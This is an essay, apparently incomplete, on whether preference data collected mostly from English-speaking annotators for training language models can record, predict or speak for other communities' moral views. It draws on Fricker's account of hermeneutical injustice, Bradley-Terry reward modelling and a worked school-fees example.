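# Whether preference data from dominant-language speakers can express other communities' values

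## How people's choices become a model's standard of a good answer

Preference data are records of which of several answers to a prompt a person chose or ranked higher. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these records and use them to train a model towards some answers and away from others. Most people who supply the records do so in English. People who think and talk about right and wrong in other languages use the same models, and some hold views they would state in terms English lacks. Whether other people's choices in English can express those views depends first on what companies do with the choices after collecting them.

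Suppose a user's brother has lost his job and asked her to pay his children's school fees. She is saving for a flat, and she asks a language model what to do. The model drafts two answers. Answer A is that she should work out how much she can spare, set a limit, and feel no guilt if the limit is zero, because the children are her brother's responsibility. Answer B is that she owes the help and should work out which aunts and uncles could share the cost and how long the flat can wait. An annotator, someone the company pays to compare answers, picks A.

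### From a choice to a score

That pick belongs to the first step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard name for the procedure. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, annotators rank answers. Second, where several people judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgments. Third, the developer fits a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the developer trains the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

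*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an early version of this pipeline in unusual detail. The researchers worked at OpenAI, and their model, InstructGPT, was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Their annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise choices, so each ranking yielded between six and 36. Because of cost, most comparisons went to only one annotator each, so the annotators' choices were pooled later, when the researchers trained a single reward model on all of them.

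Other developers combine annotators' ratings earlier. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, by having three to five annotators rate each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. They averaged the three ratings that agreed best. If even those three were more than two points apart, they discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. People would probably disagree about the school-fees prompt, so it could easily have been discarded.

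To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(a) for the score of answer a. The model is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the difference is zero and σ gives one half, so the predicted chance of an annotator picking either one is 50 per cent. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance of an annotator picking A is about 73 per cent.

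Fitting uses the formula in reverse, working from choices to scores. The reward model is a language model whose last layer produces one number instead of a word, and the developer adjusts it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 annotators pick A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. The 27 who picked B affect the result only by keeping that gap from being wider.

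The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 1.5 therefore means that annotators would probably choose that answer over a lower-scoring one to the same prompt, not that the answer is good. The formula also has no term for who is choosing. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) defines r as "the latent true reward function representing human preferences", which is a large assumption because it uses one function for all of humanity.

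In the last step, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the answers that scored well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this, with no human judgments attached. The annotator's choice becomes a standard here because it has shifted the scores of answers about school fees, and perhaps also of answers about inheritance or ageing parents that no annotator read. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) drops the separate reward model and lets developers train the language model directly on the annotators' choices. It rewrites the Bradley-Terry formula so that an answer's score depends on how much more probable the language model makes it than a fixed reference model does.

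### Who the annotators have been

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened them partly on how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American, and the rest had other nationalities, including Albanian and Zimbabwean. An automatic classifier marked about 96 per cent of the dataset as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true figure might be 99 per cent or more.

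Nearly half of the respondents came from two Asian countries, so the pool was not just Americans rating answers for Americans. The respondents all worked in English, following instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote, and mostly on prompts that OpenAI's customers had sent. A Bangladeshi annotator might well think that the sister owes the school fees, but she might not let that view guide her ratings. If she did, her choice would be one more data point for the reward model, with no record of where it came from. She would also have had few chances to apply such views, because only 1.1 per cent of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment.

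Other teams at the time recruited annotators in similar ways. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from OpenAI, reports that its annotators had various nationalities but were "more likely to be White and American". *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists excellent English among the qualities developers should look for in annotators.

Recent datasets draw on a much wider range of people and languages. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on NVIDIA's, and a fifth of its 40,476 samples are in languages other than English. Yet 85 per cent of the annotators for its general-purpose part were in the United States, Britain or Canada. The multilingual part covers 13 languages, but not Arabic, Hindi, Bengali or Swahili, and Chinese has by far the largest share, at 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues give each annotator's location, but that is a poor guide to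 the language a person thinks in. About two per cent of the annotators for the multilingual part were in Benin, and they presumably worked in French, since none of the 13 languages originated in Africa. The instructions also asked for a justification of each choice, 10 to 50 "English words" long.

That dataset is still an exception. Wang and colleagues compare it with eight earlier general-purpose sets, of which one is multilingual and two others were annotated by OpenAI's GPT-4. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes current preference datasets as "almost exclusively in English". Partly for that reason, the team, mostly at Meta, released its own multilingual set, with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

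Outsiders know less about the data behind leading commercial models than about these published datasets and pipelines. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose culture such training reflects, says that OpenAI gives few details, so the paper relies on the InstructGPT survey. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning" in its description of the training text but doesn't say whose preferences they are. For the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8, ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces a passage from Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. The passage says that workers on outside platforms do "preference selection" and that Anthropic requires the platforms to pay them fairly wherever they are, but it names no country or language.

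### Preference, value and moral view

It is tempting to describe what annotators supply as their values. What they supply is preferences, and the distance between the two is considerable.

A preference records that one person ranked answer A above answer B on one occasion, but not why. The annotator may have picked A because she thinks adults should look after their own children, because B sounded preachy, or because A was longer and looked more thorough. Length can also affect the scores of reward models trained on such preferences. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The model fitted to the English data scored the better answer higher in 84.6 per cent of pairs when both were concise, but in only 59.8 per cent when the worse one was long-winded. The model fitted to the multilingual data fell much less, from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent, which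 suggests that the bias towards longer answers came from the data.

A value is something a person cares about across many situations and weighs when making choices. Loyalty to family and self-reliance are examples, and many people hold both. Values influence people's preferences, but their influence usually shows only over many choices, mixed with the effects of taste, mood and the wish to finish the batch.

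A moral view is a claim about what is right, owed or shameful, such as "A sister with a salary owes her brother's children their schooling." The person who holds it usually thinks it binds other people too. Two people can both value loyalty to kin and still disagree about this claim. One of them may add a condition (not if he gambled the money away) or a reason (the family paid for her own schooling first). Someone who can only pick between two answers can't express either.

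The instructions annotators receive can widen the gap between their own values and the preferences they record. When Ouyang and colleagues collected training data, they told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user above everything else. For their final evaluations, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most tasks, and to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. An annotator could follow either set of instructions conscientiously without consulting her own opinion on a moral question, such as what sisters owe brothers. She could mark whether an answer "expresses moral judgment", but the yes-or-no box did not let her record which judgment it expressed.

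Ouyang and colleagues deliberately chose to align their model with the user's intention, as they inferred it, for the sake of simplicity. They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who in 2020 distinguished intentions from other possible targets for alignment, including instructions, revealed preferences, interests and values.

### Three senses of "express"

Whether preference data from speakers of a dominant language can express the values of other communities depends on what "express" means. The word has at least three senses here, and an answer for one does not settle the others.

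The data might *record* a view, meaning that someone could recover the view from them. This requires that the choices would have been different if nobody in the pool had held or understood the view. The question is whether choices between machine-written answers, made by people working in English, show any trace of the duty to pay the fees as the user's own family understands it. An annotator cannot choose an answer for a reason she has no concept of. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where a gap in shared concepts puts people at an unfair disadvantage in making their experience understood.

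A reward model might *predict* a view, meaning that it ranks answers as people who hold the view would, on new prompts as well as old ones. This could happen even if the preference data don't record that view, because language models and the reward models built from them are trained on a great deal of text before any annotator makes a choice. Zhang and colleagues think that current models have learned about a wide range of values but answer from a narrow part of that range by default.

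Prediction is also the easiest of the three to test. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, fitted reward models to four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of choices within the groups they were trained on and 69.6 per cent in the group left out. The drop was small, but all five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same guidelines. The test shows that a reward model trained on some annotators' choices can predict those of their colleagues. It leaves open whether the model could do the same for a community that supplied none of the choices and might rank the answers about the school fees the other way round.

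Finally, the annotators might *speak for* the people who hold a view, meaning that they have the standing to choose on those people's behalf. A delegate elected by a village has the right to choose for it even if she guesses her neighbours' wishes badly, while a market researcher who forecasts the village's choices perfectly does not gain that right by doing so. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did not claim this standing for their contractors. They write that they aligned their model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and deny having shown that these were the right people to ask. Coyne points out that developers seldom make clear whether annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment, to supply evidence, or to exercise some authority of their own. In this sense of "express", the question is whether people paid to choose between answers in English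 could have any standing to choose on behalf of the user's family, and what would give someone that standing.

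## What is missing when one group cannot understand another

Carmita Wood worked in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University until her boss's sexual advances drove her out. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she could not find the words to explain why she had quit. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist, and the words people used for such behaviour, like "flirting", made it sound harmless. She cited "personal reasons", and her claim failed.

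In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker uses Wood's case as a central example of hermeneutical injustice, the unfair disadvantage that comes from a gap in collective interpretive resources. These resources are the words, concepts and ways of telling a story that people use to make sense of what happens to them and explain it to others.

Hermeneutical injustice requires three things. First, there must be a gap in shared concepts, here the missing concept of sexual harassment. Second, the gap must come from what Fricker calls hermeneutical marginalization, meaning that a group has had less than a fair share in making the concepts everyone uses. Falbo (2022) explains in *Hermeneutical Injustice* that, in Wood's case, women had too little say in the law and politics that settled which reasons for leaving a job counted. Third, the gap must do harm. The primary harm is that Wood badly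 needed to make her experience intelligible and could not. The lost insurance money and the stress that followed are secondary harms.

The condition about marginalization matters because it separates injustice from bad luck. People with a disease that medicine has not yet identified can't explain what is happening to them either, and they may suffer more than Wood did, but Fricker calls this bad luck. Medina (2013) discusses the passage in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*.

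The user who asked about her brother's school fees differs from Wood because her family understands what it means to say that she owes the money. If anyone lacks the concept, it is the annotators who rated answers in English, and philosophers disagree about whether Fricker's idea covers their case.

### Whose resources are "collective"

The disagreement is about what "collective" means. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, sets out three readings using overlapping circles, one for each group's concepts. To express these readings in set notation, let $R_1, \dots, R_n$ be the sets of concepts that different groups have, and let $c$ be the concept someone needs.

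Medina took Fricker to mean the union of these sets, which contains every concept that any group has. On that reading there is a gap only if

$$c \notin R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n,$$

so every group must lack $c$. Mason (2011), in *Two Kinds of Unknowing*, and Kristie Dotson, in a paper of 2012, took her to mean that there is only one set of concepts and everybody depends on it. Either everyone has $c$ or no one does. Fricker replied in 2016 that she had meant the intersection, the concepts that just about anyone can use and expect just about anyone else to understand. There is then a gap if

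$$c \notin R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n,$$

and for that it is enough that one group lacks $c$.

The three critics were objecting to a view they found in Fricker. Medina doubts that anyone could list all of a society's concepts, because the list would leave out ideas that people are still struggling to put into words.

Whether the school-fees case can count as hermeneutical injustice depends on what "the collective resource" means. If it means the union of all groups' concepts, or the only resource there is, then there is no gap, because the family has the concept. There is then no hermeneutical injustice, however badly the annotators misjudge what the family believes. If it means the intersection, the concepts that all groups share, then there is a gap if the annotators lack the concept.

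Goetze accepts Fricker's reply, and one of Fricker's examples from 2007 supports it. Wendy Sanford, an upper-class Republican, blamed herself for her depression after her son's birth until a friend took her to a feminist meeting, where she learned about postpartum depression. Fricker counts Sanford as a victim of hermeneutical injustice, even though the women at the meeting already had the concept she needed.

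The intersection reading makes gaps very common, though, because almost every concept is missing from some group. Few people outside cricket understand the leg-before-wicket rule, and nobody thinks this wrongs cricketers. Finding a gap is therefore little evidence of injustice, and identifying the injustices depends almost entirely on the conditions about marginalization and harm.

### Understanding and being understood

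Wood could not fully understand what was happening to her, which Goetze calls a cognitive harm. In Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, another of Fricker's examples, Joe Rose knows that a man with the delusion that Rose loves him is stalking him, but he can't get his partner or the police to see it. His harm is communicative because he can't pass on what he knows.

Fricker wavers over which harm is basic, and Goetze argues that either choice excludes cases she wants to include. If the basic harm is communicative, Wood is excluded, because she does not yet have the knowledge she would need to communicate. If it is cognitive, Rose is excluded, and so is anyone whose community has developed its own concepts but can't get outsiders to understand them. Goetze proposes instead that the basic harm occurs when an important experience is unintelligible at a crucial moment, either to the person who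 has it or to the person she is telling.

One of the cases he takes from Fricker resembles the school-fees case. After the Second World War, Black immigrants to Britain from the Commonwealth saw their struggle as one for their rights as British citizens. Many white Britons saw it only as a question of whether to accept them. The immigrants could explain themselves to each other but not to the people who had power over them.

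According to Goetze, a listener's lack of a concept is only a background condition until someone tries to explain an experience to him or he goes through it himself. An annotator comparing two answers about school fees is not listening to the user's family, who may live on another continent. The user tries to explain her experience later, when she types her question and the model replies in terms that the annotator's choices helped make standard. If there is a hermeneutical injustice here, it happens in that conversation, and the preference data help cause it.

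A listener can ask a speaker what she meant. Fricker recommends that listeners make a habit of considering that someone who sounds confused may be trying to express something for which there are no shared words. In good conditions, the two can then talk until they find terms that work. An annotator can't do this because she has only two finished texts and nobody to question.

The reason the listener lacks the concept also matters. Mason objects that by calling the dominant group's resources "collective", Fricker overlooks the practices that maintain gaps in understanding. A marginalized group may understand its experience and describe it well, but the dominant group may ignore the description. Mason therefore distinguishes the unknowing that marginalized people suffer when they lack concepts for their own lives from the ignorance of dominant groups, for which she blames those groups.

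Falbo summarizes two papers from 2012 that examine that blameworthy ignorance more closely. Gaile Pohlhaus calls it *wilful hermeneutical ignorance* when people in a dominant position refuse to adopt concepts that a marginalized group has developed. Dotson calls the resulting wrong *contributory injustice*. By continuing to use prejudiced concepts when better ones are available, these people keep others from contributing to the shared stock of concepts.

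Few annotators fit either description. A contractor in Ohio who has never come across this family's idea of what a sister owes has not refused to understand it. A developer might fit if people from the community had explained the idea and the developer had changed neither its instructions nor its hiring.

Medina points out that ignorance can even benefit the people who have it. His main example is that many white Americans cannot understand their own racial position. They lose some self-knowledge, but their ignorance helps to protect their advantages, while other people bear the practical harm. Similarly, an annotator who misjudges answer B, the one that says the user owes the help, loses nothing and finishes the batch without learning of her mistake.

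### When no word is missing

The accounts so far all assume that somebody lacks a concept. Falbo argues that hermeneutical injustice doesn't require this. Her main case is that of Chanel Miller, who was unconscious when Brock Turner, a student athlete at Stanford, sexually assaulted her. Miller knew what had happened to her, and everyone who heard her accusation understood it. The concept of a rapist was available, both in court and elsewhere. But Turner's supporters thought of rapists as monsters and strangers, and of Turner as a gifted boy with a bright future, so they could not bring themselves to call him one. The judge, who seems to have sympathized, sentenced him to six months in jail, of which he served three.

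Falbo calls this *positive* hermeneutical injustice because a distorting concept crowds out a better one, whereas Wood's case is *negative* because a concept is missing. As an everyday comparison, someone can know what fruit is without realizing that an avocado is one.

Falbo traces Miller's loss of credibility to her listeners' concepts. People who think that boys like Turner can't be rapists will discount anyone who says that one of them is. On Falbo's account, then, Miller's case involves more than testimonial injustice, Fricker's term for unfairly discounting someone's word because of prejudice.

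*Interpretive injustice* (Dominik, 2025) describes cases where the listener has a concept that seems to match the speaker's but has different content. Turner's supporters, by contrast, had the right concept and failed to apply it. Dominik imagines a believer in a secular society who talks about grace and virtue. A secular listener who tried to summarize her speech, even with good intentions, would attribute claims to her that she had not made. Dominik separates this from what he calls ignorance, where the speaker's concept has no content for the listener.

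Annotators can more easily notice that they lack a concept than that they have misread an idea, because a missing concept may puzzle them, while a misreading gives them no reason to hesitate.

Misreading is the more likely problem in the school-fees case. English has words for duty, family and debt, and any English-speaking annotator has probably met people who support their relatives. But she may also be familiar with the idea of families that guilt people into giving up their savings, and see answer B as an example. She would then overlook another idea she also has, as Turner's supporters did. Or she may read "owes" as describing a debt, which the user could pay off or her brother could forgive, when the family means something that neither of them can end, which would be a misreading of Dominik's kind. Either way, she could pick A quickly and confidently.

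### Five reasons a view may be absent

If a developer finds no trace of the family's view in its preference data, there are at least five possible explanations, and they call for different remedies. For each one, it helps to ask what would change if the developer bought more choices from the same people on similar prompts.

Perhaps nobody has the concept, as with sexual harassment before Wood and other women began to compare their experiences. More choices or different annotators wouldn't help, because the people who most needed a better answer could not yet say what was wrong with the available ones. This is a hermeneutical failure however "collective" is read. But Medina warns against diagnosing it too readily, since gay people had ways of telling each other about their oppression long before anyone spoke of "homophobia". Before a word exists, people hint, hesitate and try out phrases,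 and a choice between A and B preserves none of this.

The community may have a concept that the annotators lack. More choices from the same annotators wouldn't help. Hiring people from the community might, but they would still be comparing answers that a model wrote, under instructions that someone else wrote. If the concept appears in neither the answers nor the instructions, they can only pick the less bad answer. Poor sampling may explain how the gap got into the data, but the failure itself is one of understanding, and it can affect the candidate answers as well as the people who compare them.

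If the annotators misread another community's view, more data would make matters worse. Annotators who share a misreading will agree with each other, and the developer may take their agreement as a sign of quality. Falbo and Dominik would both call this a hermeneutical failure, and they seem right, because the annotators have misunderstood what the view means. Someone who thinks a hermeneutical failure requires a missing concept would have to call it something else.

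Some annotators may understand a view well but never be asked about it. The Bangladeshi contractors who worked on InstructGPT may have known a great deal about duties between siblings, but hardly any of the prompts called for a moral judgment. The problem here is the sample of prompts, rather than a missing concept or the choice of annotators, and a developer can fix it by asking. The omission may still be unjust. Fricker uses the term "pre-emptive testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice keeps people from asking a group for information. An oversight about which prompts to include would not qualify, but a habit of never consulting certain people might.

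Asking may not be enough, either. Medina discusses Patricia Hill Collins's account of why Black women in the United States long kept silent in public about sexual violence in Black communities. They had the words and used them among themselves, but speaking to outsiders risked feeding racist stereotypes about Black men and about themselves. An annotator might think answer B is better but pick A because she expects the company to prefer it or doesn't want strangers to think her family backward. Medina counts coerced silence as hermeneutical injustice. For preference data, it seems closer to a failure of asking, since the annotator understands the view and would choose differently if an honest choice carried less risk.

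Finally, annotators who understand the view may choose accordingly and be outvoted. Suppose 27 out of 100 pick B because they think the sister owes the money, while the other 73 understand that claim and reject it. The reward model then scores A higher because of how the developer aggregates the choices, not because anyone failed to understand, so the minority's loss is not in itself a hermeneutical injustice. A different aggregation method might keep the minority's view visible, and there may be good reasons to want that.

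The developer usually can't tell which of these has happened, because the 73 choices look the same whether the annotators rejected the family's view or misread it. Wang and colleagues made this harder to find out when they combined ratings for NVIDIA's dataset. They left out the worst-fitting ratings when more than three people had rated a pair, and dropped the most disputed pairs. If only one annotator had understood what answer B meant, that annotator would have given an odd rating of this kind. Fricker advises a puzzled listener to consider that he might be the one lacking a concept, but a developer that automatically discards odd ratings has no occasion to do so.

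### Is being foreign enough?

Many communities whose views are missing from English-language preference data live far from the annotators. It is not obvious that anyone wrongs a community by failing to understand ideas from so far away.

Dominik would say that misinterpreting people can wrong them whatever their community's position. He first defines interpretive injustice only for marginalized speakers, then removes that restriction. In his final definition, it occurs when someone uses one sociolinguistic group's resources to interpret what a member of another group says, despite relevant differences between the groups. He accepts that marginalization makes the harm worse but denies that the injustice requires it. Whoever the speaker is, the listener misses what she has to say and treats her as less rational than she is. The misinterpretation also doesn't have to be part of a pattern to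 be wrong, just as a single assault is wrong without being part of one.

Dominik's comparison with assault does not support that conclusion. Assault is intentional or reckless, so someone who stumbles into a stranger on a crowded train may hurt him just as much without assaulting him. A reader who misunderstands a Finnish novel after an honest effort is more like the passenger who stumbles. Dominik's definition does not distinguish her from a reader who made no effort, so it counts a large share of conversations between cultures as injustices. His claim that a single careless misreading can wrong someone, including someone from a powerful group, is more plausible.

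Fricker's conditions suggest the opposite, because a gap without marginalization is bad luck. But she allows marginalization to be quite local. She says that Joe Rose, an educated white man, suffers a one-off moment of it. By the same reasoning, a community could have plenty of power at home but very little over a particular practice, such as making preference data.

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares Icelandic and Javanese. Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a disproportionately large presence online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little text on the platforms from which developers draw training data. Annotators in Texas might find an Icelandic idea about inheritance and a Javanese one equally foreign, and misread both. A model may still learn the Icelandic idea from Icelandic text, but it has far less chance of learning the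 Javanese one from Javanese text. The same mistake could therefore harm Javanese speakers more.

Fricker would also require the reason Javanese speakers are in this position to be unfair. Khanna and Li think it is, and trace the shortage of digital text in such languages to colonial rule and later decisions about where to invest. Their measurements only partly support this. They score 7,613 languages for strength offline and presence online, and classify 27 per cent as "Invisible Giants", which they describe as languages with millions of speakers and almost no digital presence. But the cut-offs are the medians across all languages, so a language can qualify without coming close to either part of that description. They also find that these languages are concentrated in formerly colonized regions, which fits their explanation but does not by itself rule out others.

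A misreading therefore becomes an injustice once people depend on the system that misreads them and have unfairly had no part in setting its standards. Being foreign to the system is not enough. For preference data, that means asking whether members of the community use the model, what else they could use, and why nobody collected their preferences. The last question is likely to be the hardest. A developer may leave out a language because of prejudice or because few of its speakers are paying customers, and older injustices that the developer did not commit may explain why there are so few.

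### What writers on AI claim

Writers on AI often apply Fricker's terms to AI systems. *Equity Bias (2026)*, for example, holds that hermeneutical injustice arises in AI when systems lack the concepts to interpret marginalized people's experiences. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) give a more detailed account in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, describing four kinds of injustice and classing two of them as hermeneutical.

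One of these, which they call generative hermeneutical ignorance, occurs when a model erases or misrepresents people because it lacks the cultural understanding to interpret their experience. Their example is a slideshow of images generated by Midjourney, which a blogger wrote about in March 2023. It showed Native Americans, Japanese warriors and others from past centuries posing for group selfies, all smiling broadly in what the blogger recognized as an American way. Spanish conquistadors smiled alongside Aztec warriors. If a system can misread anything, this looks like misreading, because the model gave people from many cultures the same expression, with the meaning it has in American photographs. But one slideshow from an early system is limited evidence.

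The other is access injustice, in which people have unequal access to knowledge because of who they are or what language they use. Kay and colleagues cite an experiment by Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), who asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, it gave lower figures on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli strikes, it gave higher figures in Arabic than in Hebrew, and for one of them it was more likely to deny in Hebrew that the strike had happened.

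These differences could do real damage, but they do not seem hermeneutical. Turkish and Hebrew speakers got different facts, though both groups have the concept of a casualty. Kay and colleagues call this hermeneutical because it affects people in their capacity as receivers of knowledge. That would make almost any unequal supply of information a hermeneutical injustice. The experiment is also weak evidence about preference data, because the model may have picked up the figures most common in each language's news reports, and it used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

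The paper has only one sentence on preference data, which says that neither developers' safety mechanisms nor the preferences of the people who rate answers detect a model's cultural misunderstandings. The paper does not test this claim, but there is good reason to expect it to hold, at least where raters share the misunderstanding, since they would see nothing to object to.

Khanna and Li also describe the exclusion of languages as hermeneutical injustice. In their example, a model whose training text contains no isiZulu terms for dinosaurs or evolution will be of limited use for discussing science in isiZulu, a South African language. That is a serious obstacle for isiZulu speakers, but the school-fees case involves the opposite problem. In the isiZulu example, the model has the concepts from English but lacks isiZulu words for them. The family's view would go missing only if the model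 or its annotators lacked a concept that the family has.

Mollema's *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (2025) comes closer to that problem with the idea of "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which generative AI suppresses non-Western ways of knowing. He considers questions such as "What gives life to the body?", which models tend to answer from a Western point of view. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of the paper, he draws on the terms *okra*, *sunsum* and *mogya* from the Akan, who live mainly in Ghana. English-language writers often translate these terms as soul, spirit and blood.

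A model that answers the question by talking only about oxygen and the heart leaves out the Akan account, but it may not have erased it. The same model might explain *okra* accurately when asked, which would mean it has the concept but doesn't use it by default. That would fit the suggestion by Zhang and colleagues that models have learned about a wide range of values but answer from a narrow part of that range. The example also concerns what a person is made of rather than what people owe each other, although views about duty may depend on views about what a person is.

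A critic who calls an omission erasure needs some idea of what should have been there. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) make this part of their definition of erasure in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, a paper on natural language processing. They reviewed nine papers that use the idea of erasure and found that they rarely describe a better output. Some are also vague about which social patterns make an omission wrong. One paper they discuss measured how likely a model was to complete "I am from" with each country's name, and compared the results with each country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why those two numbers should match. They credit Mollema with facing the difficulty of saying how a model should answer instead.

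Their own definition has six parts, illustrated here with the school-fees case. The *target* is whatever is supposedly being erased, here the view that the user owes the help. The *object of analysis* is where to look for it, such as the model's answer, though they allow that it could be the annotation of the training data. The *base knowledge* is what the answer ought to reflect, which for a general-purpose assistant may include how families outside the English-speaking world think about money. The *background conditions* are social patterns that the answer should not repeat, perhaps a history of treating such duties as backward. The *alternative* is an answer that repeats those patterns less. *De-emphasis* is the difference between the two answers, for example when the actual answer mentions the duty only as pressure the user should resist.

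The hardest part to fill in is what a better model would tell the user. It might tell every user in this position that she owes the money. It might say so only to a user whose family believes it, or it might explain the family's view to every user and let her decide. Each would require annotators to prefer different answers, so a critic who has not chosen among them cannot say what the preference data should have contained.

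## What a choice between two answers can record

Even a critic who knows what the preference data should contain has to ask whether choices between answers can hold it. A sceptic could argue that they can't:

1. Annotators choose only among the answers the developer shows them.
2. They judge those answers with their own interpretive resources.
3. A reward model learns from choices only those differences between answers that affect what people choose.

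Preference data cannot record a moral view if it depends on a difference that annotators do not notice or that no pair of answers contains. A reward model therefore cannot learn the view from those data.

All three premises sound obvious, but each needs a qualification, and the qualifications decide how much of a community's view can get through.

### What annotators notice

People can respond to a difference they can't name. Carmita Wood had no concept of sexual harassment, but if someone had shown her one reply telling her to laugh the matter off and another treating her boss's behaviour as a serious wrong, she would probably have preferred the second. With enough annotators like her, a reward model could have learned to score such replies higher before anyone had the term. The premise about interpretive resources is therefore too strong if it means that annotators can choose only on grounds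 they could state. They do have to be sensitive to the difference, and an annotator isn't sensitive to it if they read "you owe him this" and "you could help him" as two ways of giving the same advice.

The annotator still has to pick one of the two answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorts annotators' responses into four kinds. A *genuine preference* reflects the annotator's values or tastes. A *constructed preference* is one she forms on the spot from whatever features stand out, and she might choose differently in another context. A *non-attitude* is a pick she makes only because the task requires one. A *measurement artefact* reflects a fault in the process, such as a confusing instruction. In all four cases, the data records only that she picked A. An annotator who overlooks the duty to pay the fees picks on length or tone, or more or less at random, and the record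 doesn't show that she overlooked it.

### A worked example

An invented example can show how pooling everyone's choices affects a minority's view. Suppose a developer has two drafts of a reply about the school fees. They match in length, tone and practical advice, but only the first, the duty answer, treats the help as something the user owes. The second is the plain answer. Ten per cent of the annotators belong to group B, whose members share the family's view, and the rest belong to group A. For group B the duty answer scores 2 points higher, so by the Bradley-Terry formula its members pick that answer with probability σ(2), or about 88 per cent of the time.

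If group A's members don't notice the duty, they pick each answer half the time. The duty answer's share of all choices is then

$$0.9 \times \sigma(0) + 0.1 \times \sigma(2) \approx 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.881 \approx 0.538,$$

and the difference in score that best fits this share is ln(0.538/0.462), or about 0.15. The same calculation gives the other results below.

| Whose choices | What group A makes of the duty | Group A's difference in score | Share picking the duty answer | Fitted difference |
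|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Does not notice it | 0 | 53.8% | 0.15 |
| Everyone's | Misreads it as pressure on the user | −1 | 33.0% | −0.71 |
| Everyone's | Understands it and disagrees | −1 | 33.0% | −0.71 |
| Group B's only | – | – | 88.1% | 2 |

When group A overlooks the duty, the sceptic's claim of "no trace" is an exaggeration. Choices would split evenly without group B, and its members shift the split by 3.8 percentage points. But the developer would need about 660 comparisons of these two answers to tell so small a lead from chance. It might gather that evidence across many pairs that raise similar duties, but the fitted difference would still be about 0.15, less than a tenth of the 2 that the duty is worth to group B. Collecting more choices from the same pool would make the developer surer of the 0.15 but would not bring it closer to 2.

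Misreading the duty answer does more damage than not noticing how it differs from the plain one, because misreading reverses the recorded preference. The reward model then scores the duty answer lower than the plain one, and a language model trained with it becomes less likely to say that the user owes the help.

The two rows where group A's difference is −1 are identical, so the developer can't determine from these choices whether group A misread the duty answer or understood it and disagreed. To learn more, the developer could add a sentence to the duty answer explaining what the family means by "owes", then ask group A to choose again. People who had misread the answer should pick it more often, while people who disagreed with it should mostly choose as they did before. But the developer must first suspect a misreading, and someone who understands the view has to write the added sentence.

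The table leaves out the case where no pair of answers differs on the duty. Suppose honouring the duty adds some amount d to an answer's score. If both answers in every pair honour it, or neither does, then d cancels out of the difference in scores, r(a) − r(b), and every value of d fits the data equally well. The sceptic is right that these choices contain no evidence about d. But the reward model will still have to score an answer that honours the duty when the language model writes one, and that score won't be neutral on the duty. It will depend on what the reward model learned from ordinary text before it was trained on the annotators' choices, and on features that happen to go with the duty, such as a warmer tone.

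### Who made the choice

The developer can recover the difference of 2 by fitting Group B's choices separately. Pooling the data hides it because the reward model receives people's choices but not their identities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model as input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instructions she was given.

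"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of an imaginary company whose chatbot helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of whom come from high-income families, whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information they may need to afford college at all.

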